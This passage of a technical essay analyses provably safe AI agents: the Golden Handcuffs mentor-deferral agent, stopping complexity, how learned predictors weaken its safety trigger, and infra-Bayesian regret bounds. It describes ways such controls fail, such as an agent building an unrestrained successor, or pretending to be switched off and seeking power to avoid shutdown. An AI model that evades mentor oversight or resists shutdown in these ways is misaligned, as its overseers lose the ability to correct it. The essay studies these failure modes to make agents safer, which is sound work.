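These turns become rarer, but slowly. At the millionth step, a new one starts with probability 1/100, so mentors are in control about 70% of the time. A program that acts once an hour takes 114 years to reach that step. At the billionth step, mentors are still in control about 26% of the time. A shorter horizon greatly reduces this share. With γ = 0.9, mentors are in control about 19% of the time at the millionth step, but the hourly program then plans only about ten hours ahead.

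### How to tell someone when to stop

The agent would have no reason to treat the valves as dangerous if it gave disaster a negligible probability. Its prior keeps that probability from being negligible by linking it to how easily a program can single out the present moment.

Andreev, Posobin and Shen (2017), in *Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited*, explain the idea with a driver who needs to know which exit to take. The exit's number takes more digits the further away the exit is. "The first exit after the first bridge" is equally short wherever the bridge is. "The last exit before the bridge" isn't allowed, because the driver cannot recognize that exit on reaching it.

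The *stopping complexity* of a moment is the length of the shortest program that reads the history as it unfolds and halts at exactly that moment. The first time anyone opens the left valve and the first night below −15 °C both have low stopping complexity. An unremarkable evening may have no shorter description than its number in the sequence. Vovk and Pavlovic (2016), in *Universal probability-free prediction*, introduced stopping complexity as "time complexity", to judge whether a failed prediction should be excused because it came at a rare moment.

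For the formal version, take a universal computer U that reads a history x from one tape and a program p from another, and can never move back on either. Write U(x, p)↓ if it halts having read all of x and p and nothing beyond them. With |p| as the length of p in bits,

K_stop(x) = min { |p| : U(x, p)↓ }

M_stop(x) = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all p with U(x, p)↓.

M_stop, the *stopping probability*, is the chance that U halts at exactly this moment if coin flips determine every bit of the program. A program can halt only once, so the stopping probabilities of all the moments in a history add up to at most 1. A history of any length can therefore contain at most 1,000 moments with a stopping probability of 1/1,000 or more.

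M_stop is at least 2^(−K_stop), since the shortest program alone contributes that much. Vovk and Pavlovic report a proof by Alexander Shen that M_stop can exceed 2^(−K_stop) by more than any constant factor. A moment can therefore have a large M_stop because many longer programs halt there, even though no short one does.

The standing instruction to ring the caretaker on the coldest night on record is one stopping program. Stopping probability accounts for all such instructions at once and gives shorter ones more weight. But like the 2020 theorem, it offers little protection from a danger such as limescale if the danger leaves no simple trace in the readings.

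### Why the optimizer never goes first

Ebtekar and Cohen give their agent the same prior as AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent. This prior covers every environment that a computer program can simulate. An environment whose program is n bits long starts with weight 2^(−n). Drawing an environment from this prior amounts to running a universal computer on random bits.

By their safety theorem, there is a constant c such that the safety trigger applies whenever M_stop of the history is at least c/(L + 1), and when the agent does act for itself, it always picks an action after which M_stop is below that threshold. The proof works by constructing a disaster for every moment that a program can single out.

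1. Combine two programs, p′ and q. The first simulates some environment and produces ordinary observations and rewards. The second only watches the history. Until q halts, the combined environment behaves exactly like p′. Once q halts, every reward is −L.

2. The combined environment is itself a program, made of a fixed instruction i followed by the bits of p′ and q in alternation. It is therefore already in the class, and nobody has to add it.

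3. Find its probability. Random bits begin with i with probability 2^(−|i|), and q then halts at exactly the present moment with probability M_stop. The chance that p′ fits the history so far is the same as for the prior as a whole, so it cancels when the agent updates on that history. The agent must therefore give a probability of at least 2^(−|i|) · M_stop to permanent disaster starting now.

4. Disaster is worth −L and anything else is worth at most 1. V\* is therefore at most 1 − (L + 1) · 2^(−|i|) · M_stop, which is −1 or less once M_stop reaches 2^(|i|+1)/(L + 1). The constant c is 2^(|i|+1).

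5. Repeat the argument for the moment just after an action. If the agent is acting for itself, its best action has a value above −1, so M_stop after that action must be below c/(L + 1).

Now let E be any event that a program can recognize from the history and the latest action, and let K(E) be the length of the shortest program that does so. "Halt the first time E happens" is then a stopping program only slightly longer than K(E). It follows that, for some constant C that depends on the computer, if

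L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

the optimizing policy is never the first to cause E. Only a mentor can be. The designer does not have to name E, and L covers every event up to that length at once.

The agent may need more than one precedent before it can perform the act itself. The optimizing policy can cause E for the nth time only if n · (log₂(n + 1))² exceeds L / 2^(K(E) + C). If L is a thousand times larger than the corollary requires, the first 36 occurrences must all come from mentors.

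The 2020 agent needed a far more extreme setting because its safety bound depends on the probability of the true environment. If that probability is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and E takes 20 bits to describe, keeping the chance of failure to 1% requires 1 − β to be below about 10⁻³⁸. Golden Handcuffs needs L to be about 10⁶ × 2^C, and its guarantee has no exceptions, so there is no failure probability to limit.

The corollary limits the program's actions, but not the results it observes afterwards, such as a crack in the boiler. If the program turns an ordinary dial in an ordinary way and the boiler cracks, the guarantee still holds. The theorem ensures only that a mentor takes over immediately after the first crack, if a short program can recognize a crack from the readings. To rule out the crack itself, a short program would have to identify the action that would cause it before the result is known.

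If the mentors are short programs, the single event "the latest action is one that no mentor would ever take" covers everything they would refuse to do. But the event's length grows with the length of the mentors' programs. A mentor that takes a thousand bits to describe would require an L of at least about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and a caretaker with thirty years' experience would surely take more bits than that.

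### The true world is still in the mixture

Golden Handcuffs assumes realizability, meaning that the true environment μ has a prior weight w_μ above zero, but the safety proof never uses this assumption. The proof requires only that the class of environments include the combined programs, and the class of all computable environments does. The theorem is therefore similar to the argument about paired copies of world-models, except that the prior already includes the copies.

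The assumption matters for how often the agent calls for help. If real rewards are never negative, the expected number of steps with V\* ≤ −1 is at most

L / (1 − γ) · ln(1/w_μ).

The logarithm comes from comparing the agent with a second forecaster that copies its predictions but gives negative rewards zero probability and rescales the rest. Let α be the probability the agent gives to a negative next reward. Each time a non-negative reward arrives, the second forecaster has given it 1/(1 − α) times the probability the agent did. On average, the second forecaster cannot predict better than the true distribution, which gives any outcome at most 1/w_μ times the probability the agent's mixture does, because the mixture includes it with weight w_μ. Taking logarithms then shows that the expected sum of the α's is at most ln(1/w_μ).

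This sum limits the total probability that the agent can wrongly give to negative rewards. V\* can fall to −1 only if the agent gives negative rewards an average probability of at least 1/L over its horizon, so every override uses up part of that total. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears because the agent may predict negative rewards many steps ahead, and experience can't refute those predictions until then.

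For an event with K(E) = 20 bits and C set to 0, L must be 2²⁰, or about a million. With γ = 0.99 and w_μ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the bound is 1,048,576 × 100 × 69.3, or about 7 billion steps. A program that acts once an hour would need roughly 830,000 years to take that many steps.

This is only an upper bound. It allows for the case where every override comes from the smallest doubt that can cause one. The safety theorem forces a handover at no more than (L + 1)/c moments in an entire history, fewer than a million here. The actual number of overrides could be anywhere below 7 billion, and Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments that would narrow it down. But setting C to 0 is optimistic, since each additional bit doubles both L and the bound.

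The bound grows much more slowly with the complexity of the world than with the complexity of the danger. Changing w_μ from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ multiplies the bound by 100, while raising K(E) from 20 bits to 40 multiplies it by about a million. If w_μ were zero, the optimizing policy would still never be the first to cause E, but the program might keep calling the caretaker forever.

### Catching up with the best mentor

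The capability theorem also depends on w_μ. It bounds the gap at each step between the value of the best mentor's policy and that of the agent's, leaving out mentors that the agent very rarely selects. The gap is zero if the agent is ahead. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected sum of the squared gaps over T steps grows no faster than T^(2/3) · ln T. For any fixed ε > 0, the expected number of steps on which the agent trails by ε or more therefore grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε). They describe this as regret of order T^(2/3+ε). For the sum of the unsquared gaps, the theorem gives a weaker limit of order T^(5/6) · √(ln T), which is still a vanishing share of T.

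The exponent 2/3 comes from balancing two quantities. If random turns start with probability t^(−a), the steps spent on them add up to roughly T^(1−a). The mixture's predictions become accurate for whatever the agent does, but errors about a mentor's policy show up only during that mentor's turns, and the loss from those errors grows as T^(2a). Both quantities grow as T^(2/3) when a = 1/3. As in the 2020 theorem, every comparison starts from the agent's current situation.

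The constants are very large because the bound includes a factor of about L². With the numbers used above and a single mentor, the bound falls below T only after about 3 × 10⁴³ steps. Before then it is trivial, since no gap can exceed 1 and the sum of T squared gaps therefore cannot exceed T. The theorem shows that the agent eventually catches up, but it guarantees nothing over any period that would matter to a building's owner.

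### What the restraint blocks and what it misses

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent treats good and bad novelties alike. If a simple event amounts to doing better than any mentor can, the agent will not bring it about. Using the boiler setting that halves the fuel bill may be one such event. The agent can still improve on its mentors by combining familiar actions in complicated ways, but the theorem does not protect against harm that arises in the same way. More adventurous mentors would widen the range of permitted actions, and Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using formal verification to show that such mentors are safe.

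The guarantee depends heavily on the mentors, who must always know a safe action, even in a situation that the agent has created. Unlike an overseer with a veto, they do not have to recognize every catastrophic action.

The agent might also build a successor without the restraint. A mentor who then takes control of the original agent may be unable to stop the successor. The safety theorem would rule this out if building a successor were a simple event that no mentor had ever caused. But an agent could write the necessary code through thousands of ordinary steps, and there may be no short program that can identify which step completes the successor.

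The optimizing policy also plans as if it would never have to yield. Ebtekar and Cohen compare this to an older proposal in which an agent plans as if its off button did nothing, so that it has no reason to guard the button. Such an agent might learn that people scrap machines that keep running after someone presses the button. It could then pretend to be off, and later seek power to avoid having to pretend. Ebtekar and Cohen expect Golden Handcuffs to be more robust, because a fall in the agent's predicted value brings in a mentor who can redirect it or shut it down. That seems plausible, but they do not prove it.

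Finally, no computer can run the agent, and no program can decide in general whether V\* has fallen to −1. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks, which may approximate this kind of prediction, could replace the ideal mixture. This substitution could change when the agent defers, and *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) shows that the margin needed to preserve those decisions grows in proportion to L + 1.

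## What remains when the ideal predictor is approximated

When a trained network replaces the ideal mixture in Golden Handcuffs, the network's predictions determine which actions look best and when the agent calls a mentor. If the network overrates a dangerous branch, the predicted value stays high, the safety trigger stays off, and the agent's calculations don't reveal the error. Bengio and colleagues list a similar unsolved problem for their guardrail, where an agent may learn to find loopholes in a learned estimate of risk. Suwandi worked out how much errors in a learned predictor can affect an agent's plans and its decisions to defer.

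### Training error and coverage

Suwandi compares the ideal mixture ξ with a learned predictor ρ over episodes of H steps. The worlds in the training episodes are drawn from the prior, and a fixed policy β chooses the actions. A predictor that gave probability q to what happened next pays log₂(1/q) bits, so an outcome it gave 1/2 costs 1 bit and an outcome it gave 1/8 costs 3 bits. The *training error* η is the average number of bits per episode that ρ pays beyond what ξ pays:

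η = average over training episodes of the sum over steps of log₂( ξ(what happened) / ρ(what happened) ).

Forgetting can keep η above zero however long a network trains. For example, if the first reading is a fair coin flip and the second always repeats it, a network that has lost the first reading when it predicts the second has an η of at least 1 bit.

If η is zero, ρ agrees with ξ on every branch that training can reach, but its predictions on all other branches are unconstrained. The *coverage ratio* κ compares the branches the agent will visit with those reached in training. Each history and next action has a probability under the deployed policy and a probability under training, both taken from ξ, and κ is the largest ratio of the first to the second. If the heating program opens the bypass every night but the bypass opened on only one night in 100 during training, κ is at least 100.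 If the program does anything that never happened in training, κ is infinite. If the error in training is η bits, the error in deployment is at most κη bits.

### How far the predicted value can be wrong

Since a single new action makes κ infinite, Suwandi also proves a bound that tolerates rare lapses in coverage. Choose any number c of at least 1, and call a branch poorly covered if deployment reaches it more than c times as often as training did. Let δ(c) be the probability that an episode enters such a branch. For rewards scaled so that an episode's total lies between 0 and 1, every policy satisfies

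| value under ξ − value under ρ | ≤ δ(c) + √( ½ · ln 2 · c · η ).

The proof uses a hybrid predictor that copies ξ until the episode enters a poorly covered branch and copies ρ from then on. The hybrid and ξ can differ only in episodes that enter such a branch, which adds at most δ(c) to the error. The hybrid and ρ differ only on well-covered branches, where the total error is at most cη bits. By Pinsker's inequality, if two distributions differ by x bits, the probabilities they assign to any event differ by at most √(½ · ln 2 · x). With η = 0.0001, c = 100 and δ(c) = 0.02, the predicted value is wrong by at most about 0.08.

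Both terms are necessary. Suppose a valve was never opened during training, and the deployed program opens it with probability q. If opening it is worth 1 under ξ and 0 under ρ, the value error is q even though η is zero, so the first term is needed.

The square root is needed even when training covered every action. Suppose a safe setting gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, while a risky one gives 1 with probability 0.4 under ξ and 0.6 under ρ. If 1% of training episodes used the risky setting, η is only 0.0012 bits, but a planner using ρ picks the risky setting and loses 0.1 in expected reward. Changing the probabilities to 0.45 and 0.55 halves the loss but divides η by about four. As the probabilities get closer to 0.5, a bound proportional to κη would therefore eventually fall below the real loss.

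### Ten zeros in a row

In another of Suwandi's examples, the planner chooses ten binary actions and then receives a reward of 0 or 1. Every sequence except ten zeros earns a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, and ρ predicts this correctly. Ten zeros earns it with probability 1/4, but ρ predicts 3/4.

Training chose each action by a fair coin flip, so it produced ten zeros in one episode out of 1,024. The prediction error in those episodes is about 0.79 bits, which makes η about 0.0008 bits. The planner picks the sequence with the highest predicted reward, which is always ten zeros. That sequence is 1,024 times rarer in training than in deployment, and the planner loses 1/4 by choosing it. The bound allows a value error of 0.52, close to the actual error of 0.5.

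"Ten zeros" may be rare in training even though it is very easy to describe. The ideal mixture in Golden Handcuffs is automatically cautious about the first occurrence of such a simple event, but a trained predictor has to learn that caution from few examples or none.

Experiments have found the same tendency in trained systems. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested planners that repeatedly sample action sequences and keep those with the best predicted outcome. In one task, steering through a door between two rooms, the plan succeeded on 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds of search but only 39% after 30, although its predicted cost kept falling. Among problems that an earlier plan had solved, the predicted cost scored 0.51 at telling failed plans from successful ones, where 0.5 is chance. The distance between the predicted final state and the training data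 scored 0.47. A deferral rule based on either measure would have been nearly useless for this task.

This failure was rare in six of the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, where the final plan failed on at most 8% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. As a partial remedy, Tian and colleagues trained a small network to infer the actions from the predicted states, and penalized plans whose actions did not match the inferred ones. This raised success on the door task to 76%, but it did not identify individual bad plans reliably enough to decide when to call a mentor.

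A more accurate model makes such errors smaller but may not eliminate them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that, for policies that may change over time, a world-model either ranks them all in exactly their true order, rates them all equally, or strictly reverses the order of at least one pair.

### When the decision to defer can flip

Golden Handcuffs defers when the best available value, which can lie anywhere from −L to 1, is at or below a threshold of −1. Let b be the largest value error that the bound allows for any policy under consideration, on the scale from 0 to 1. Since the agent's range is L + 1 wide, the corresponding error in its values is (L + 1)b. The planner may also fall short of the best value under ρ by some amount ζ. Suwandi proves that the ideal and learned rules make the same decision whenever the ideal value is further from the threshold than

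(L + 1)b + ζ.

Within that margin the decision may flip. Values cannot exceed 1, so a decision not to defer is never more than 2 above the threshold. If L is a million and the planner is perfect, b must be below about 2 in a million to guarantee even the decisions furthest above the threshold. Because of the square-root term, η must then be below about 10⁻¹¹ bits per episode, even if every branch came up as often in training as it does in deployment.

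Training puts little pressure on the predictor to be this accurate. At L = 1,000,000, the ideal value falls to −1 when the probability of permanent disaster reaches about 2 in a million, assuming every other future earns the full reward. If a predictor puts this probability a thousand times too low, its loss rises by only about 0.00002 bits, even if every training episode passes through that situation. But it predicts a value of 0.998, so the program does not ring the caretaker.

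Ebtekar and Cohen mention a variant that checks directly whether permanent disaster is likely in the near future. This would not make the problem easier, because the check would have to detect the same 2 in a million to give equally strong protection.

Suwandi proposes deferring whenever the learned value is at or below −1 + (L + 1)b, a conservative rule that never misses a deferral the ideal agent would make. But if (L + 1)b is 2 or more, the threshold is at least 1 and the program always defers. Each additional bit in an event's description doubles the L that the safety theorem requires, which halves the b that the rule can tolerate and divides the tolerable η by four.

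These are worst-case figures, and a real predictor may do much better. Suwandi also notes that a larger L does not necessarily make an implemented agent less safe, because it changes the values and chosen policies as well as the margin. Still, the calculation shows that ordinary measures of training accuracy cannot establish that the safety trigger works.

### Rare histories and rare worlds

An agent decides whether to defer partway through an episode, after a particular history. If training reaches that history with probability p, the error on the rest of the episode can be as large as η/p. Suppose hard frost comes in one training episode out of 1,000 and η is 0.001 bits. The predictor may then be wrong by one bit whenever there is frost. For instance, it could treat a reading that is certain to follow frost as a coin flip, and so misjudge the value of a plan that depends on that reading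 by 1/2. If frost became rarer, η would approach zero while the error after frost stayed the same, so no proof can remove the factor 1/p.

However, the errors on a list of histories, weighted by the histories' probabilities, add up to at most η if no history on the list is a continuation of another. One kind of frosty night can account for all of η, but a thousand equally rare kinds cannot each do so. There is no guarantee for a history that training never reached.

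A similar problem arises when the true world has a low initial probability. The ideal mixture's total prediction error in the true world is at most of order log₂(1/w), where w is that world's initial probability, so even a very low w is fairly harmless for an ideal agent. Approximation removes this protection, because it can add an error of order η/w, as Li and Teng (2026) proved in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*. If w is one in a million and η is 0.001, the logarithm is about 20, but η/w is 1,000.

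Li and Teng also proved that this penalty is unavoidable for infinitely many computable worlds. They take a sequence of observations that is certain in one world but rare in the mixture, and replace the predictions that follow it with coin flips. Training seldom reaches that point, so the change adds few bits to the average loss. The extra squared error, averaged over all worlds according to the prior, is at most 0.69η. A predictor can therefore score very well on average and still predict very poorly in the world where it actually runs.

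Suwandi shows that the penalty can grow to order κη/w when the agent chooses its own actions, because a rare action can multiply the effect of a rare world. The factor 1/w appears only to the extent that the history has revealed which world the agent is in. The two buildings with unlabelled valves look identical until a valve opens, so only the penalty for rare actions applies to the prediction about the first valve. The penalty for rare worlds can also apply to predictions made after that valve opens.

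### Deferring at the same moments but acting differently

The learned agent can be less safe than the ideal one even if their deferral rules match perfectly. In a version of Suwandi's example with the valves, buildings A and B are equally likely, the correct choice has a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0, and the program defers if its best value is 0 or less. Neither program defers, but they open different valves. Under ξ both valves have a value of 1/2, and the ideal program breaks the tie by opening the left one. Under ρ the right valve has a value of 0.51, so the learned program opens that one.

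Neither program rings the caretaker. In building A, the ideal program saves the boiler and the learned program destroys it. Each valve was opened half the time during training, so κ is only 2, and η is about 0.00014 bits. Moving 0.51 closer to 0.5 makes η arbitrarily small without changing the result.

The ideal program was lucky in building A, and in building B the results are reversed. The example shows that agreement about when to defer gives no information about the safety of the actions taken between deferrals, but it does not show that approximation makes an agent more dangerous on average. Suwandi notes that the example is not a counterexample to Golden Handcuffs, which would call the caretaker here if L were large enough.

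The conservative rule may close this gap for Golden Handcuffs. The safety proof requires only that the ideal value just after the chosen action is above −1. This holds if the learned value at that point exceeds −1 by more than (L + 1)b, where b is calculated for everything that follows the action. A mentor would therefore still have to be the first to cause any sufficiently simple event. But b may be as large as 1 for an action never taken in training, and the program would then have to defer. Suwandi's theorems also assume a finite horizon and probabilities that sum to one, so they do not yet cover the original agent.

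### What takes the place of realizability

The value bound assumes that the learned predictor ρ is close to the ideal mixture ξ on the training distribution, and that training covered the branches the deployed agent will visit. Neither assumption requires ξ to be accurate about the real world. If the designers train only on simulations of building A, and the program then does exactly what it did in training, η can be 0 and κ can be 1. The program would then match ξ perfectly but could still crack the boiler in building B.

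A trained version of Golden Handcuffs would also need to learn the imagined disasters that its safety proof relies on. It would have to learn them from simulated worlds where the first occurrence of a simple event leads to ruin, and accurately enough to meet the margin.

Neither assumption is easy to check. The loss measured on a finite dataset does not establish η, and Li and Teng show that the expected η can be infinite for any finite amount of data, because a predictor may give probability zero to something it has never seen. Coverage depends on the ideal mixture, which nobody can compute. If the mixture includes every computable sequence, no single computable predictor can keep η bounded as the horizon grows. One of those sequences always continues with a symbol that the predictor gives a probability of at most 5/8, so its loss in that world is at least 0.68 bits at every step.

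A limit on the error at every history would avoid the coverage problem, but low average loss does not imply such a limit. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) assumes one for the error in an agent's learned utility, and the agent's safety violations then grow only in proportion to that error. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a regression method whose error does not grow with the mismatch between training and use, provided that some function in the class is close to the truth everywhere.

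Changing the training data can improve coverage more directly. Suwandi proves that if a share γ of training episodes follows a given policy from start to finish, the coverage ratio for that policy is at most 1/γ, so 1% of episodes is enough to keep the ratio at or below 100. But a careful caretaker's records will not include episodes in which someone opens the wrong valve, and nobody will crack real boilers to collect them. They would have to come from a simulator, which helps only if its designers already know what happens when that valve opens.

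## Hypotheses that describe the world only in part

Cohen and Hutter's agent and Golden Handcuffs both use hypotheses that assign a probability to everything the agent might observe. Such a hypothesis is false if it is wrong about anything, including things irrelevant to the decision. *Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of learning developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, allows hypotheses that describe some features of the world and leave the rest unspecified. These hypotheses can be true even if the world is too complicated for the agent to model.

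### Sets of probabilities

A *credal set* is a closed convex set of probability distributions, which means that it includes its own boundary and every weighted average of its members. For a yes-or-no question it is simply an interval, such as every probability of frost from 0.3 to 0.45. The agent judges each action by the lowest expected reward that any distribution in the set predicts, and takes the action for which this figure is highest:

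a\* = argmax over actions a of [ min over distributions ν in the set of E_ν(reward of a) ]

Cohen and Hutter apply a similar rule to a set of complete world-models. They treat the whole set as one hypothesis. The set can include distributions that no program could compute.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates the rule with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A bet pays $100 if the next ball has a given colour. People usually value bets on red and black equally within each urn, but pay less for bets on the second. No single probability of red in the second urn explains this, because its two bets would then be worth $100 together, just like those on the first. If the probability of red can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, each bet on the second urn has a worst-case value of $40.

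### Zeros in the even places

Suppose a program observes a sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0 and the odd ones follow no known rule. Kosoy used nearly the same example in an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan. Any computable world-model also assigns definite probabilities to the odd bits, and every such model may be wrong because there may be no program that generates them. The credal set of all distributions that put zeros in the even places is true whatever the odd bits are.

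Before each bit, the program can guess it or ask a mentor. A correct guess earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and asking earns 0.6 either way. These are the worst-case rewards:

| Choice | Even bit | Odd bit |
|---|---|---|
| Guess 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Guess 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guess by tossing a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ask the mentor | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The program therefore guesses 0 on even bits and asks on odd ones, earning an average of 0.8. It defers because its hypothesis makes no claim about the odd bits, and it does not have to detect anything wrong with that hypothesis. If asking earned only 0.4, it would toss the coin instead.

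By comparison, if the odd bits are all 1s, a Bayesian program whose hypotheses are all coins of fixed bias settles on a probability of about 0.5 for every bit, so it asks every time and earns 0.6. But Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in 2011 that one ideal Bayesian predictor, a version of Solomonoff's universal predictor, eventually learns that the even bits are 0, whatever the odd bits are. No computer can run that predictor, so partial hypotheses mainly help agents with small hypothesis classes.

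### Updating after an observation

adamShimi (2021), in *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, explains why it is not enough to apply Bayes' rule separately to each distribution in the set. Doing so discards the information about which distributions predicted the observation well. It can also lead the agent to abandon the plan that had the best worst case at the start.

Infra-Bayesian updating instead attaches a weight and an offset to each distribution. Suppose one distribution gives a frosty night a probability of 0.25 and another gives it 0.75, and both predict a reward of 0.8 if the night is mild. After a frost, the first has a weight of 0.25 and an offset of 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. The other has a weight of 0.75 and an offset of 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. If a plan earns x after frost under the first distribution and y under the other, its worst-case value is the lower of

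0.6 + 0.25x and 0.2 + 0.75y.

These are the same sums the agent would have compared before the frost, so it has no reason to change its plan. If the set contains only one distribution, the rule gives the same choices as ordinary Bayesian updating.

### What a regret bound promises

The theorems concern an agent that acts in T rounds and starts with a class of partial hypotheses, each of which assigns a credal set of outcomes to every action. In each round the agent acts, and an imaginary opponent picks any distribution from the set that the true hypothesis h\* assigns to that action. The opponent can take everything that has happened so far into account. Writers on the subject nickname it Murphy, but it merely stands for whatever the hypothesis leaves open. The reference value is the best worst case available to someone who knows h\*:

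V\* = max over actions x of [ min over P in h\*(x) of E_P(reward) ]

regret = T · V\* − expected total reward.

If each pair of bits counts as one round, V\* is 1.6 in the bit game. An agent whose regret grows as √T therefore earns an average of at least 1.6 per pair, minus a shortfall that shrinks as 1/√T. But if the odd bits are all 1s, an agent that earns 1.6 per pair has no regret by this definition, even though it could have earned 2.

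Several partial hypotheses can be true at once. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) points out that an agent with low regret under every hypothesis in its class earns at least about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. If the class also contains the hypothesis that the odd bits are all 1s, and this is true, the guarantee rises to 2.

If every hypothesis in the class is false, the theorems guarantee nothing. A designer can guard against this by adding a hypothesis that allows any outcome, which is always true. But in the bit game this hypothesis guarantees only 1.2 per pair, which the program can get by always asking the mentor. The class therefore needs a true hypothesis that is specific enough to be useful.

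If there are only a few actions, the agent doesn't need hypotheses. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, note that a standard algorithm, Exp3, then has regret of roughly √(KT), where K is the number of actions. Exp3 gradually favours actions that have given high rewards, while still trying the others, and gets nearly as much reward as the best fixed action would have. Under any true partial hypothesis, that action would have given a reward of at least V\* per round, so the guarantee holds even for true hypotheses that nobody has thought of.

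There are nine ways to handle a pair of bits, so √(KT) over 10,000 rounds is 300, or 0.03 per round, before constants and logarithms. With a million possible actions it is 100,000, ten times the number of rounds, so the bound is useless. An agent needs hypotheses when there are too many actions to try them all.

### What has been proved, and at what cost

Kosoy's 2024 thesis covers some problems with infinitely many actions. In one example, a program sets the traffic lights where a road crosses two others, one leading from a residential neighbourhood to the beach and the other to the cinema. Each hypothesis specifies the average traffic on the crossing road and the average total number of leisure trips, but not how those trips divide between beach and cinema, which may depend on the weather, the films or the lights. Kosoy proves that regret over N days grows no faster than √N, up to logarithmic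 factors.

The theorem requires each hypothesis to restrict only the average outcome, using linear equations. Kosoy notes that hypotheses expressed as inequalities, such as "this setting earns at least 0.6 on average", often lead to poor regret bounds. Requiring equations is awkward because many safety claims are naturally inequalities.

Appel and Kosoy's method applies more widely. It estimates the outcomes of actions with a simulated prediction market in which each hypothesis has its own bettor. If a hypothesis is true, its bettor profits on average whenever the market's odds fall outside the hypothesis's credal set. With n hypotheses, a bettor that starts with 1/(2n) of the money can multiply it by at most 2n, because total wealth stays constant. The market's total error relative to a true hypothesis is therefore at most ln(2n/δ), with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 hypotheses and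 δ = 0.01, this bound is about 12.

The method needs an extra bettor that profits when the market overestimates rewards, because the market's predictions can agree with a true hypothesis and still be too high. For example, a prediction of 0.9 agrees with the hypothesis that an action earns at least 0.7, but it is too high if the action really earns 0.8.

Appel and Kosoy also cover tasks that take several steps, if every episode starts afresh. With H steps per episode, S states, A actions and T episodes, regret is at most of order H√(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors. Consider a heating program with 24 steps a day, ten states and three actions, scaled so that a day's guaranteed reward is at most 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound falls below the trivial limit of T only after about 1.7 million days, or 4,700 years. The algorithm is also not computationally efficient.

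Kosoy and Pathak found a special case solvable in polynomial time with regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. The possible actions and outcomes must each form a ball, and both the rewards and the restrictions must be linear. The simplest version of their learner keeps a record of average outcomes that have been shown to be possible, and picks the action with the best worst case among them. It repeats that action for a block of rounds and expands the record if the block's average outcome doesn't fit it. This can happen only a logarithmic number of times, and in the other blocks the learner earns nearly V\* a round. This version has regret of order T^(2/3), which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved to √T by ending a block as soon as the evidence is strong enough. For T = 10,000, T^(2/3) is about 464 and √T is 100.

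Small changes make the problem NP-hard, so a fast method for every case almost certainly does not exist. For example, replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the shape that represents probabilities over a finite list, makes finding the best action NP-hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example where finding the best action is easy but learning is still hard.

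### Experiments with a working agent

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee et al., May 2026) presents a small working agent that handles a finite number of outcomes and stores only the corner points of its sets. When each set had a single member, the agent made exactly the same choices as a Bayesian agent in four simple gambling problems.

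In another test, one lever pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and another pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Both probabilities may change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second lever, however often the first pays more. This guarantees an average of at least 0.4 a step. At worst it loses 0.3 a step compared with the better lever, while an agent that always pulls the first lever can lose 0.5. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that were certain of one extreme pair of probabilities, and they acknowledge that an agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second lever. The test shows that a Bayesian agent's choice can depend on an arbitrary prior, but not that every reasonable prior leads to worse results.

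The most relevant test has a trap. One lever pays with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent does not know which is which. In risky worlds, the better-paying lever also carries a small chance of a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent treats safe and risky worlds as two possibilities without probabilities, while the Bayesian agent starts with a definite probability of a risky world. These are the results when both simply choose the action that looks best:

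| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In a safe world, each pull of the worse lever adds 0.4 to regret, so a median regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 such pulls. The agent avoided catastrophe by almost always choosing the worse lever, which gave a reward less than half as often as the other.

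This is good evidence that the worst-case rule protects against a badly chosen prior, but not about misspecification, because every agent had the true world among its hypotheses and the Bayesian agent just gave it too little weight. The designers had also told the infra-Bayesian agent about the trap. Aryal and colleagues note that its regret still grows in proportion to time.

### How weak are the guarantees?

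The main criticism of the theory is that such a regret bound permits some very foolish behaviour. Suppose that having the radiators on earns 0.5 an hour and having them off earns 0, while sunshine adds anything from 0 to 0.5 in a way that no hypothesis describes. V\* is then 0.5. When sunshine adds the full 0.5, the program could earn 1 an hour with the radiators on. But it could also turn them off, earn 0.5 from the sunshine alone and have no regret, even though it has learned that turning them off always loses 0.5 an hour. The bound lets the program give up as much reward as it gains from sources that its hypotheses do not describe.

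One reply is to add more hypotheses. If the class includes "sunshine adds at least 0.3 on average" and this is true, V\* rises to 0.8. However, the designer has to say over what period the average applies. Ever longer spells of cloud and sun would eventually refute the hypothesis for any fixed period, and the program can't check an average over its whole lifetime until that lifetime ends.

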